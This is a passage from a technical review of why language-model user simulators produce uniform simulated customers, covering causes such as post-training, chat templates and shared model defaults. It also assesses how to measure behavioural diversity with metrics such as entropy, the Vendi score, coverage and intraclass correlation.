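Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time can't fix the uniformity alone. They base this on the finding that stopping Think models from reasoning before they answered left the answers just as uniform. This rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but it is only weak evidence about other prompts.

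Other prompts recover some variety. Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems at once with a probability for each, and diversity stayed at around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's level, through the later stages of training. They also tried the prompt in a task close to user simulation, where models played people whom a persuader was asking to donate to a charity. It produced more resistance, more changes of mind and a more realistic spread of donations. The tuned models could evidently still play reluctant donors, although they seldom did so with an ordinary prompt.

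Rewording a prompt may change the text more than the ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five rewordings. The most effective rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised a measure of how many independent directions the pooled answers' embeddings spread in from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be chance. The most common idea's share did fall, though, from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the model could classify. A developer who rewrites a simulator's prompt might likewise get simulated customers who sound different but mostly do the same things.

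Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, directly tested whether training can remove a model's ability to act differently on request. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side and, in separate runs, towards the other. At intervals, they gave the models new questions, with or without an instruction to answer from a particular side.

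With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when they had no guidance. As training continued, they became worse at following instructions to take the other side. Preference training had the same two effects on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1, and a weaker KL penalty strengthened both effects.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether models that failed to take the other side could still identify which answer belonged to it. In most failures, they could not. The researchers briefly trained Llama-3.1 models that had almost entirely lost the ability, teaching them to match answers to viewpoints. The rates at which the models identified the right answer and followed instructions to take the other side both rose from near zero to over 90%. Without an instruction, the models mostly kept their trained preference. Part of the improvement may reflect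 practice with similar wording, because the recognition questions closely resembled the instructions.

This experiment used deliberately one-sided training, so it can't show how much a commercial chat model has lost. Some models that failed on multiple-choice questions could still argue for the other side in their own words, although this ability declined later. The study still gives developers a reason not to assume that telling a model "you are impatient and give up easily" will work. The model may be patient only by default, or it may poorly understand what an impatient customer would do.

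### Assistant habits in the user's role

The most likely reason simulated customers are so forthcoming and polite is that the model keeps its assistant habits when it plays a user. Post-training rewards courtesy, complete answers and attention to every instruction. A model with these habits may treat each item in the user goal as something to deliver, and so tell the agent everything at once.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the difference in terms of speakers. A base model has learned from the text of a great many authors. When it continues a conversation, its prediction is a mixture over the people who might be speaking:

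P(message | conversation) = the sum, over possible speakers, of P(speaker | conversation) × P(message | conversation, speaker)

If the conversation reveals little about the speaker, it could be any of many people, so the next message can vary widely. But post-training aims for one consistent voice, so most of the probability in the formula goes to a single speaker, and the conversation has little influence on who that is.

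Kang and colleagues tested this on user simulation with seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its tuned version. The models wrote the user's next message in real conversations from five collections. On Reddit threads and two collections of chats with AI assistants, the researchers compared these messages with the real ones using MAUVE, a score on which 1 means the two sets of text are indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the tuned versions scored substantially lower.

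The clearest sign of assistant habits came from a travel-planning task in which the user had a private list of preferences. People stated an average of 0.9 preferences per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. When the assistant opened one conversation by asking how the user was, the person said they were fine. The tuned model also said it was fine, but added that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

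These counts overstate the difference in behaviour between tuned and base models. A language model did the counting, and the tuned models' preferences were easier to detect because those models tended to repeat the wording of the list, while base models paraphrased it.

The differences were much smaller when the researchers compared what users did in each message. They labelled acts such as requesting or giving information in conversations about booking travel and restaurants. They then compared sequences of three acts with those in the human conversations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). After tuning, the score rose from 0.330 to 0.346 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 0.331 to 0.389 for Qwen3-14B. It fell from 0.325 to 0.321 for Qwen2.5-14B, which means tuning made that model very slightly more human. The evidence that tuning changes how simulated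 users write is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes the order in which they do things.

The base models continued a plain transcript, whereas the tuned models were told to simulate the user, so the difference in prompts may also account for part of the gap.

Assistant habits don't explain every departure from human behaviour. In the τ-bench conversations, even UserLM-8b, a model trained to play users, gave too many details. GPT-4o expressed more doubt there than people did, which one wouldn't expect from a confident assistant.

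### Chat templates

The software that runs a chat model formats each conversation with a template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. The model's post-training examples contain the same markers, so the markers may come to trigger the style of those examples. User simulators are particularly susceptible because their messages usually go in the assistant's slot.

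Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the effect by giving five tuned models the same requests with and without the template. The nine tasks included everyday questions, stories, news and travel recommendations. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote endings for short stories, for instance, the average distance between its endings was 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without it. Requests for random news, repeated 1,024 times, produced mostly science stories with the template, but also sport, health and politics without it.

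To find out which part of the template was responsible, they replaced the markers with meaningless ones in the same layout, and in another version kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both versions still produced less variety than the bare request, so the model apparently responds to the structure of a chat even without the exact markers. With the template present, the model was also less uncertain about the next word early in each answer, so it settled on a direction sooner.

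Removing the template can make a model worse at following instructions. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with the template and then left it out, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 31% to 16%. A simulator built this way might produce more varied customers who don't pursue the goals they were assigned. A model fine-tuned without any template scored 31% and was also more varied on most tasks, which suggests that the harm comes from what the model has learned to associate with the template's markers. Developers who use a commercial model usually can't try either option, because the provider's software adds the template.

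All of this evidence comes from stories, news and questions, and the study did not simulate customers. It is still relevant to the comparison by Kang and colleagues, whose base models worked from plain transcripts. Some of the apparent effect of post-training in that comparison may be due to format.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

A simulated user's goal might be to exchange a chair, with no instructions on when to mention the order number, whether to question the shop's rules, or how many errors to tolerate. People fill these gaps in different ways, but *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) argues that models fill them the same way every time. It also argues that developers can mistake changes in output from one prompt to the next for behavioural variety.

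They tested the idea on simulated users who ask an assistant for coding help. Following the method of Mehri and colleagues, they grouped descriptions of user behaviour into clusters and measured the share of clusters containing real users that also contained at least one simulated user. The simulators received the user's goal either alone, with a persona from PersonaHub (a large public collection), or with a list of behaviours found in real conversations.

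| Simulator | Goal only | Goal and persona | Goal and behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 40% | 36% | 78% |

The last column uses the shorter of two behaviour lists that Triaridis and colleagues tried. GPT-4o covered more than twice as much of the real range when the prompt named the behaviour, so it could evidently produce these behaviours but often didn't produce them when the prompt left the choice open. This is direct evidence about user simulation, and it suggests that most of these models behave alike more because of their defaults than because of lost ability. GPT-5-mini gained much less, so naming a behaviour isn't always enough.

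The personas reduced coverage for four of the five models. A persona that gives someone's job or interests doesn't specify whether that person argues with a refusal, so the model can produce the same behaviour as before.

Showing a model examples of the missing variety may not help much either. In another experiment, Triaridis and colleagues had a model write weather reports for ten cities. Its reports covered 21% of the combinations of conditions in the real data, and 24% when the prompt included a full set of varied reports. When the researchers sampled the conditions themselves and told the model which ones to describe, coverage rose to 68%.

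Simulated users behave alike when a choice is left open because the model defaults to courtesy and full disclosure. This default comes from its training.

### Different models with the same defaults

Combining several models, each with its own default customer, may not produce a varied population of simulated users. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, with 50 answers to each request from every model, and reports 25 of the models in detail. Answers were very similar both within and across models. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

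Schaeffer and colleagues show that these numbers overstate the similarity. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, where similarity is only about 0.1, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues emphasise. Pairs in general exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

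Some evidence for shared defaults doesn't rely on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The share was 90.2% in answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied from 43 other models. There is no matching figure for people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

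Jiang and colleagues don't know why models converge, but they mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible causes. Typicality bias would add to the effect. If several base models learn from similar text, similar replies will be the most probable in each, and raising each distribution to a power above one will make those replies more probable still.

For user simulation, the evidence is mixed. Triaridis and colleagues found that the choice of model can matter a great deal. Given only a goal, GPT-5.5 covered 63% of real behaviour, while GPT-4o covered 30%. But they report coverage for each model separately, which doesn't show how much the behaviours overlap. If GPT-4o's customers mostly do what GPT-5.5's customers already do, adding them would barely widen the population's range.

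### Why higher temperature does not remove the cause

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature t, the software raises every word's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results, so a value above 1 makes unlikely words more likely. Raising the temperature looks like the exact reverse of typicality bias. In the refund example, a temperature of 3 turns 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

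The reversal works in the example because temperature is applied to whole reactions. A real model applies it to one word at a time, so a high temperature also raises the probability of words that make no sense. At a temperature of 3, the model would usually produce gibberish long before it produced a customer who walks away. When Lanchantin and colleagues changed the temperature to get more varied personas, the quality of the personas fell sharply.

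A tolerable temperature is too weak to undo very large differences that training has created in how likely replies are. If one reply is 22,000 times as likely as another, a temperature of 2 applied to whole replies would still leave it about 150 times as likely. When Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method that discards very unlikely words to keep the text coherent, 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may not increase diversity, so this result is only weak evidence that other sampling methods would fail too.

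Raising the temperature also doesn't change the prompt, the template or the assistant's habits. Yun and colleagues found that it increased variety much less when the chat template was present. A simulated customer inclined to disclose everything will probably still do so at a higher temperature, but in different words.

### Tests that would tell the causes apart

A developer can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time while keeping the user goals and the assistant fixed. This requires running each goal many times and recording what the simulated customers do, such as when they give their order number and whether they object or leave.

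| Comparison | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Base model against the tuned model after each stage of training, all continuing the same plain transcript | The largest drop in range shows whether imitating examples or preference training did more harm |
| How often each behaviour occurs in the base model and in the tuned model | Typicality bias: common behaviours become more common and the order stays the same. Assistant habits: courtesy and full disclosure overtake behaviours that used to be more common |
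| The same tuned model with and without its chat template | Template effect: the range widens without it |
| The goal alone against the goal with a stated behaviour, such as leaving after the first refusal | Open choices: the behaviour appears once the prompt names it |
| Where it does not appear, a question about which of two replies an impatient customer would send | Lost recognition: the model picks the wrong reply. If it picks the right one, it knows the behaviour but does not act on it |
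| A hundred conversations from one model against twenty from each of five models | Shared defaults: the mixed population covers hardly any more behaviours |

The second comparison helps distinguish typicality bias from assistant habits, since both predict a narrow population. Suppose the base model's customers are curt in 50% of conversations, neutral in 30% and effusive in 20%. If the tuned model's customers are curt in 78%, typicality bias is a good explanation. If they are effusive in 78%, typicality bias can't be the main explanation, because it raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which doesn't change their order.

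Base models sometimes drift away from the conversation, and in these tests a customer who forgets the chair and starts discussing football would count as a new behaviour. The developer should compare only conversations that stay on the goal, as Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, and report how many conversations this excludes for each model. The developer should still include conversations with mistakes that a real customer might make, such as giving the wrong order number.

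The first two comparisons require a model with a publicly released base version, and ideally a released copy from each training stage, as with Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. Developers can normally run just the last three on a commercial model that is available only through a chat interface.

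## Measuring spread inside a simulated population

A developer who has no conversations from real users can still measure how much simulated users differ from one another. This takes a set of comparable conversations, a way of describing what each user did, and a formula that turns the descriptions into a score. Most published work is about the formulas, but poorly chosen conversations or descriptions can produce a high score even when the users behave alike.

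### Setting up a fair test

Every persona should pursue the same user goals, or the score will partly measure differences in what users want. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, tested eight customer personas, including a "Busy Multitasker" and a "Vague Storyteller", on customer-service agents. All eight went through the same five scenarios, so a conversation's topic did not indicate which persona was speaking.

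The assistant should also be the same for every user, and it helps if it puts them all through similar events. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) had an AI therapist interview simulated patients, raising the same topics in the same order and spending one to four turns on each. Someone developing a shop assistant could similarly have it refuse one request and make one mistake in every conversation. Otherwise, some simulated customers will seem patient only because nothing went wrong.

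*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) controls the assistant more tightly by showing it a recorded conversation and having it follow the same course. This requires recordings and limits how much a difficult customer can change the rest of the conversation.

The developer should run each persona several times on each goal, because a single run can't show whether an unusual reaction came from the persona or from chance. Most diversity scores have no natural scale, so the developer should also run the same number of conversations with no persona. These all repeat the same simulated user, so their score shows how much diversity comes from reruns alone.

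Compared conversations should be about equally long, since a customer who writes ten messages has more chances to object than one who writes three. The developer can compare only the first few messages of each conversation. But length is also behaviour, and cutting every conversation after four messages hides the difference between a customer who left then and one who stayed for another ten. The developer should separately record how long each customer stayed and how the conversation ended.

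### Choosing a behaviour representation

A behaviour representation is the set of features, labels or numbers that a program uses to represent a conversation when comparing users. It should cover only the user's messages, because the assistant's replies would make all conversations look more similar.

| Representation | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | The words a user writes and how often they recur | Conduct. Two customers who accept a refusal in different words look different |
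| Labelled dialogue acts | What each message does, such as requesting, informing, objecting or thanking | Tone, the amount of information in a message, and any act without a label |
| Fixed attribute schema | Answers to a set list of questions about the conversation | Any behaviour that nobody put on the list |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers for each text, with similar texts close together | The reason two texts are far apart, which may be topic, style or conduct |

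Embeddings are the easiest to produce because they need no labels, but different embedding models capture different features of text. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sentences from Wikipedia. When they switched to an embedding model designed to capture writing style, the measures no longer tracked how varied the topics were. Paglieri and colleagues similarly warn that embedding-based scores for open-ended text have difficulty separating differences in meaning from differences in style or incoherence.

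For a simulated shop, a short attribute schema is probably the safest start. It could record when the customer gave the order number, how many items the first message mentioned, how the customer reacted to the refusal, and who ended the conversation. A language model can fill it in, as long as the developer checks a sample by hand. Alternatively, a model can describe each user's behaviour in free text, as Mehri and colleagues do when they compare simulated users with real ones.

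### Measures of wording

Self-BLEU measures how much the users in a population repeat one another's phrases. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score for how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each user's messages against those of all the other users and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. It tends to rise as the population grows, because every extra user adds phrases that others might match. It also counts "I want my money back" and "please refund me" as different, although both customers are asking for a refund.

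Hathidara and colleagues use three statistics that measure how rich a text's vocabulary is:

- MATTR, the moving-average type-token ratio, takes every stretch of 50 consecutive words, divides the number of distinct words in it by 50, and averages the results.

- Yule's K measures repetition. It equals 10,000 × (S − N) / N², where N is the number of words in the text. To get S, one squares the number of times each distinct word occurs and adds up the squares. A higher K means more repetition.

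- HD-D is the number of distinct words one would expect in a random draw of 42 words from the text, divided by 42. A word that occurs f times in a text of N words appears in the draw with probability 1 − C(N − f, 42) / C(N, 42), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. HD-D adds up these probabilities for all the distinct words and divides by 42.

MirrorBench calculates all three separately for each conversation, so they measure how varied one user's words are, not how much users differ from each other. A thousand copies of one user with a varied vocabulary would get a high average. The statistics also work poorly on short texts. The human participant in the air purifier task used only seven words to answer two of the agent's questions, too few for a window of 50 or a draw of 42. In one of the four datasets that Hathidara and colleagues used, users wrote so little that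 MATTR became the plain ratio of distinct words to all words, which is usually higher for shorter texts.

The results also varied by dataset. In one collection of clarifying conversations, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 used a more varied vocabulary than people did, but in another, every simulator used a less varied vocabulary than people. The simulators that language-model judges considered most human did not consistently have the vocabulary closest to people's. Hathidara and colleagues acknowledge that these statistics don't fully capture differences in how users interact, such as whether they take the initiative or repair a misunderstanding. A developer can use the statistics to detect repetitive text, but not to measure behavioural diversity.

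### Entropy of labelled behaviour

Once each conversation has labels, entropy measures how evenly a population is spread over them. If p is the share of users with a given label, the entropy is

H = −(the sum, over all labels, of p × ln p)

Raising e to the power H turns the entropy into an effective number of behaviours, which is easier to interpret. Four equally common reactions to a refusal count as four. In the refund example from the discussion of typicality bias, 50% of the base model's customers accept, 30% dispute the refusal and 20% leave, which gives an effective number of 2.8. The tuned model's shares are 78%, 17% and 5%, which gives 1.9. A plain count of reactions would be three for both models.

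Entropy depends on how behaviours are labelled. Splitting "accepts" into "accepts with thanks" and "accepts without thanks" can raise the score without any change in the customers. Entropy also doesn't account for how similar labels are, so these two count as just as different as "accepts" and "leaves". In small samples, entropy tends to be too low because rare behaviours are often missing.

The developer should calculate entropy over users rather than messages, because users who all behave alike can still produce an even mix of polite and impolite messages. To do this, the developer first summarises each user, for example as mostly polite or mostly impolite.

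### Pairwise distances

Distance measures work with embeddings or numerical scores. The most common is the average pairwise distance, which is the mean distance between all pairs of users. A polarised population can score higher on this measure than a more varied one. Suppose a developer scores customers' patience from 0 to 100. A population spread evenly over the scale has an average distance of about 33, while one with half its customers at 0 and half at 100 has about 50, though it contains only two kinds of customer.

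The average distance also becomes less informative as variety increases. If the distance between two users is 0 when they are the same kind and 1 otherwise, a large population with k equally common kinds has an average distance of 1 − 1/k. Going from two kinds to four raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.875 to about 0.94. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out this weakness.

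The minimum pairwise distance is the distance between the two most similar users. It is meant to catch duplicates, but one pair of near-identical users brings it close to zero however varied the others are. It was the noisiest of the six scores that Paglieri and colleagues used. A steadier alternative, which Su and colleagues call the Chamfer distance, is the average distance from each user to the nearest other user. It falls as the population grows, because each user is more likely to have a close neighbour.

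### Geometric measures of coverage

Other scores measure how well simulated users, plotted as points, fill a space with a few chosen dimensions. For example, a shop developer might place customers on two scales, one for patience and one for how much they disclose. Paglieri and colleagues use such scores to judge persona generators and take the dimensions from questionnaires.

| Score | How it works | How it can mislead |
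|---|---|---|
| Convex hull volume | The volume of the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them | A few extreme users make it large even if everyone else is in one small cluster |
| Monte Carlo coverage | The share of 10,000 random points in the space that lie within a set radius of at least one user | It counts a region as missing even if no real person would ever be there |
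| Largest empty region | The largest distance from any of 10,000 random points to the nearest user | One gap determines the score, and it may be a combination that makes no sense |

If the radius for Monte Carlo coverage is too large, any population appears to cover the whole space. To set the radius, Paglieri and colleagues generated artificial populations of the same size whose points fill the space almost evenly. They found the smallest radius at which such a population covers at least 99% of the reference points, repeated this 1,000 times, and used the average.

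A larger population therefore gets a smaller radius, which makes high coverage harder to achieve. When Paglieri and colleagues used their best generator to produce populations of 100 personas instead of 25, coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.59, while convex hull volume rose from 0.36 to 0.68. The larger populations look less diverse by coverage but more diverse by hull volume, even though the same generator produced both sizes. A developer should compare these scores only between populations of equal size.

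Geometric scores are also hard to use with embeddings, which often have hundreds of dimensions. In 384 dimensions, for instance, the convex hull of 100 users has zero volume. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions first avoids this problem but discards most of the information.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, estimates how many distinct kinds of user a population effectively contains. It requires no labels, only a similarity between every pair of users, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n users, these similarities form a table with n rows and n columns. The next step is to divide every entry by n and calculate the table's eigenvalues, numbers that show how the variation is divided among independent patterns. For this table they are never negative and always add up to 1, so one can treat them like shares and calculate their entropy:

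Vendi score = exp(−(the sum, over all eigenvalues λ, of λ × ln λ))

Suppose 90 of 100 simulated customers accept every refusal and the other 10 walk out. Similarity is 1 between customers in the same group and 0 between customers in different groups. Two of the eigenvalues are then the groups' shares, 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 98 are zero and add nothing to the entropy. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, so the population counts as e^0.325, or about 1.38, kinds of user. With two groups of 50, the entropy is 0.693 and the score is exactly 2.

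Unlike the average distance, the Vendi score depends on how traits combine. Suppose half of the customers are terse and half are chatty, and half argue while the other half accept. Two customers have a similarity of 1 if they share both traits, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. If all the terse customers argue and all the chatty ones accept, the score is 2. If the four combinations are equally common, the score is 2.83. The average distance is about 0.5 in both cases.

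The Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity measure. In the metaphor experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical embedding similarity of about 0.7. If two equal groups of customers have that similarity instead of 0, the eigenvalues become 0.85 and 0.15, and the score drops from 2 to 1.53. A low score on embeddings can therefore mean that the users are alike, or that the embedding model gives all text on the same topic a high similarity. Comparing the score with that of the population without personas helps, because both scores come from the same embedding model.

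Rare behaviour contributes little to the standard score, which is a drawback for stress tests. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores whose "order" determines how much rare kinds count, with the standard score at order 1. For the groups of 90 and 10, order 2 gives 1.22, while order 0 ignores the groups' sizes and gives 2. Order 0 is less useful for finding rare customers when similarity is measured with embeddings, because it counts every eigenvalue above zero. Since no two conversations are exactly alike in embeddings, it would count nearly every user as a separate kind.

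### Which measures respond to real changes in diversity

Su and colleagues tested the measures on datasets whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of categories, how evenly items were spread over them, and how different the categories were, changing one at a time in five steps with 10,000 items at each step. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly by diversity. They ran the test first on artificial points and then on the Wikipedia sentences.

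Six measures did well on all three tests with artificial points, but none met the same standard on real text. Average pairwise distance did only about half as well on text as on artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against it. Convex hull volume, which they calculated in two dimensions, came last. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and summarises its structure, did best. Its average correlation with the correct order was 0.88 on text, where 1 is perfect. Su and colleagues recommend the Vendi score as the next choice when no single aspect of diversity matters most.

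This is the best available comparison, but it used single encyclopedia sentences and datasets far larger than most simulated populations. The rankings may differ for, say, a hundred conversations about refunds. Some results also changed when the researchers used another embedding model, so a developer should try at least two.

A developer can run a similar test on a small scale by writing two sets of 20 conversations by hand. In the first set, customers behave in four clearly different ways, with five conversations for each. In the second, all the customers behave alike but use different words. A measure that doesn't score the first set clearly higher is unsuitable for that shop, whatever its results on Wikipedia.

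### SimAI's measure based on attributes

Li and colleagues avoid some of the problems with embeddings by recording what simulated patients reveal about themselves. Their schema has 141 attributes in 14 interview topics, such as coping strategies, avoidance and the quality of support from friends. They extract the values that a patient expresses for each attribute and compare two runs by their Jaccard distance:

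distance = 1 − (number of values in both runs) / (number of values in either run)

If a patient copes by walking and drinking in one run, and by walking and phoning a sister in another, the runs share one of three values, so the distance is 2/3. The measure averages these distances over all pairs of runs, then over attributes, topics and patients. It skips a pair of runs if neither contains a value for the attribute.

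Li and colleagues report diversity separately from attribute coverage, which is the share of the 141 attributes for which a patient expressed at least one value in any run. If the two were combined, a simulator could score as more diverse just because its patients reveal more. Inconsistent disclosure still raises the diversity score, though. If a patient mentions alcohol in one run and never discusses it in another, the distance for that attribute is 1, the maximum.

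Each of the four simulators in the comparison played 45 patients, four times each, from profiles of two to five sentences. SimAI, a model trained to act on a network of a patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviours, had the highest behaviour diversity, 0.973 out of 1. But its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.94 without this training and with only the patient's profile, so the method added about 0.03. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish good simulators from very good ones. The scores may be high partly because the extraction step records similar answers, such as "worry about work" and "job stress", as different values.

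A second score, simulation diversity, averages the embedding distance between each response and its nearest neighbour, then multiplies the result by the share of responses that are long and varied enough to compare. SimAI scored 0.392 and the base model 0.33. The multiplication prevents a simulator from scoring well on a handful of answers, but it also penalises terse patients. One clinician in the study praised SimAI's patient for exhausted replies such as "Numb" and "Not sure", the kind of answers this score discounts. This would be a serious flaw when measuring customer simulators, which already produce too few fragments.

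Li and colleagues tested the scores by comparing sets of ten conversations with the same patient to sets of ten conversations with different patients. The embedding score was always higher for the different patients. The attribute score was higher for them in about 79% of comparisons, so it fairly often rated ten conversations with the same patient as more varied than ten with different patients.

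Both scores measure variation between reruns of one profile. This suits the study, which aimed to expand a brief profile into many plausible patients, but a developer who wants each persona to stay recognisable would treat much of that variation as noise. Many of the 141 attributes also describe a patient's history, such as earlier diagnoses, rather than their behaviour in the interview. A schema for shop customers should consist mainly of behaviours.

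### Variation within and between groups

A single total can hide how much of the variation lies within groups and how much lies between them. For groups of equal size, the total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the groups' means. Suppose a developer again scores patience from 0 to 100, for two age groups of equal size.

| | Group means | Standard deviation within each group | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
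|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40 and 60 | 20 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Simulated customers | 25 and 75 | 5 | 25 | 625 | 650 |

Both populations have an overall mean of 50. The real groups' means are each 10 points away from it, which gives a between-group variance of 10² = 100. The simulated groups' means are each 25 points away, which gives 25² = 625.

The simulated population has more total variance than the real one, but only 4% of that variance is within groups, compared with 80% for real customers. Two simulated customers of the same age are nearly identical, so the population consists of two stereotypes. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this in surveys, where models greatly exaggerated how much political leaning explains people's answers.

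A developer without data on real customers can't know that the correct share is 80%. But if age explains 96% of the variation in patience, the simulated users' patience is almost certainly being dictated by their age. Developers should therefore report the variance within groups whenever they report the total variance.

### Persona effects and rerun noise

The same calculation shows whether personas change behaviour. Each persona becomes a group, and its reruns are the members. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes each result as the sum of an overall mean, a stable difference due to the persona, and variation between repeated calls. The share of variance due to the persona is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

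ICC = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance between reruns)

A value of 1 means each persona gives the same result every time, so all the variation is between personas. A value of 0 means personas differ no more than reruns of the same persona would by chance. A value of 0.5 means half of the variation comes from the personas.

A developer can't simply use the variance of the personas' averages in this formula, because averages over a few runs differ by chance even if the personas do nothing. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) corrects for this with

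ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

where k is the number of runs per persona, W is the variance between reruns of a persona, averaged over personas, and B is k times the variance of the personas' averages. If the personas have no effect, B and W are about equal and the ICC is close to zero. With three runs, B = 10 and W = 4, it is 6 / 18, so the personas account for a third of the variation.

*The Chameleon's Limit* used three samples per persona and measured seven features of the text. The average ICC was 0.505 for Qwen3-4B, the most consistent model, and 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her. More than 80% of MiniMax-M2-Her's variation was therefore noise, and the apparent differences between its personas were mostly due to chance. In *Stable Personas* (2026), by contrast, the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variance in scores from self-reports and observers' ratings, and reruns explained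 about 7%. This large effect is unsurprising because the study assigned personas of different intensity and then scored how strongly each came across.

The choice of model can matter more than the persona. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analysed simulated online discussions in which different models played the participants. Personas explained between 5.6% and 8.6% of the variation in comments per post, while the model explained between 10.2% and 31.7%. With two models, differences between whole runs explained 35%. A developer who combines several models in a population should give every persona to every model, because otherwise the effects of persona and model cannot be separated.

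The ICC needs one number per conversation, such as the position of the message in which the customer first objected. To compare whole transcripts, Konnelly and colleagues calculate how similar every pair of conversations is, then find the probability that a pair with the same persona is more similar than a pair with different personas. A probability of 0.5 means that the personas are indistinguishable. As a check, they shuffle the persona labels, which should bring the result back to about 0.5.

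Personas described by adjectives and typical phrases were barely distinguishable, with scores close to 0.5, while personas with explicit rates for features such as hedging and politeness were moderately distinguishable. The similarity measure compares short sequences of characters, so it mainly detects writing style. A developer could run the same test with a representation of what the simulated users do.

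A high ICC doesn't guarantee a diverse population, because personas can differ consistently but only slightly. If some of twenty personas always wait five messages before objecting and the rest always wait six, the ICC is high but the variance between personas is tiny. The developer therefore needs both numbers.

Counting distinct prompts cannot replace any of these measurements. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with 23 persona dimensions that allows almost six trillion prompts. To vary customers with the same basic profile, the scheme adds random noise to their traits. At the lowest noise level tested, 12.4% of opening messages were still near-duplicates. At the highest, only 0.4% were, but almost a third of the traits had moved out of the category specified in the profile, and a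 customer meant to be patient might snap in the first message.

### Whether the variation is real

A malfunctioning simulator can raise all of these scores. A simulated customer who forgets the goal, starts answering as the assistant or writes in an implausible style adds to the entropy, occupies an empty region and counts towards the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using their score together with a separate measure of quality. For user simulators, this means at least excluding conversations in which the simulated user abandoned the goal, as in the comparison of base and tuned models.

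Asking a language model whether each user is plausible catches some of the remaining errors. When Paglieri and colleagues had three models judge 1,000 personas from their best generator, the models rated between 93.0% and 99.2% as realistic. But this check covers one persona at a time, so it can't show whether a believable type of customer makes up 20% of a shop's customers or almost none.

Experts can find varied simulated users convincing in one respect but not in another. The 30 mental-health professionals and trainees who interviewed SimAI's patients gave them an average of 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of the four simulators. But SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best simulator. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the behavioural variety may have looked like inconsistency. Konnelly and colleagues found that simulated customers who matched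 their assigned style more closely didn't necessarily sound more natural.

Differences in an assistant's performance can't settle the question either. In 49,331 conversations that Khedar and colleagues analysed, agents achieved the goal 67.0% of the time with the easiest persona and 51.2% with the hardest. The researchers take this as evidence that the personas reproduce real differences in difficulty, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet checked how realistic the simulated messages are. Some of the harder personas may therefore be hard because the simulator plays them badly.

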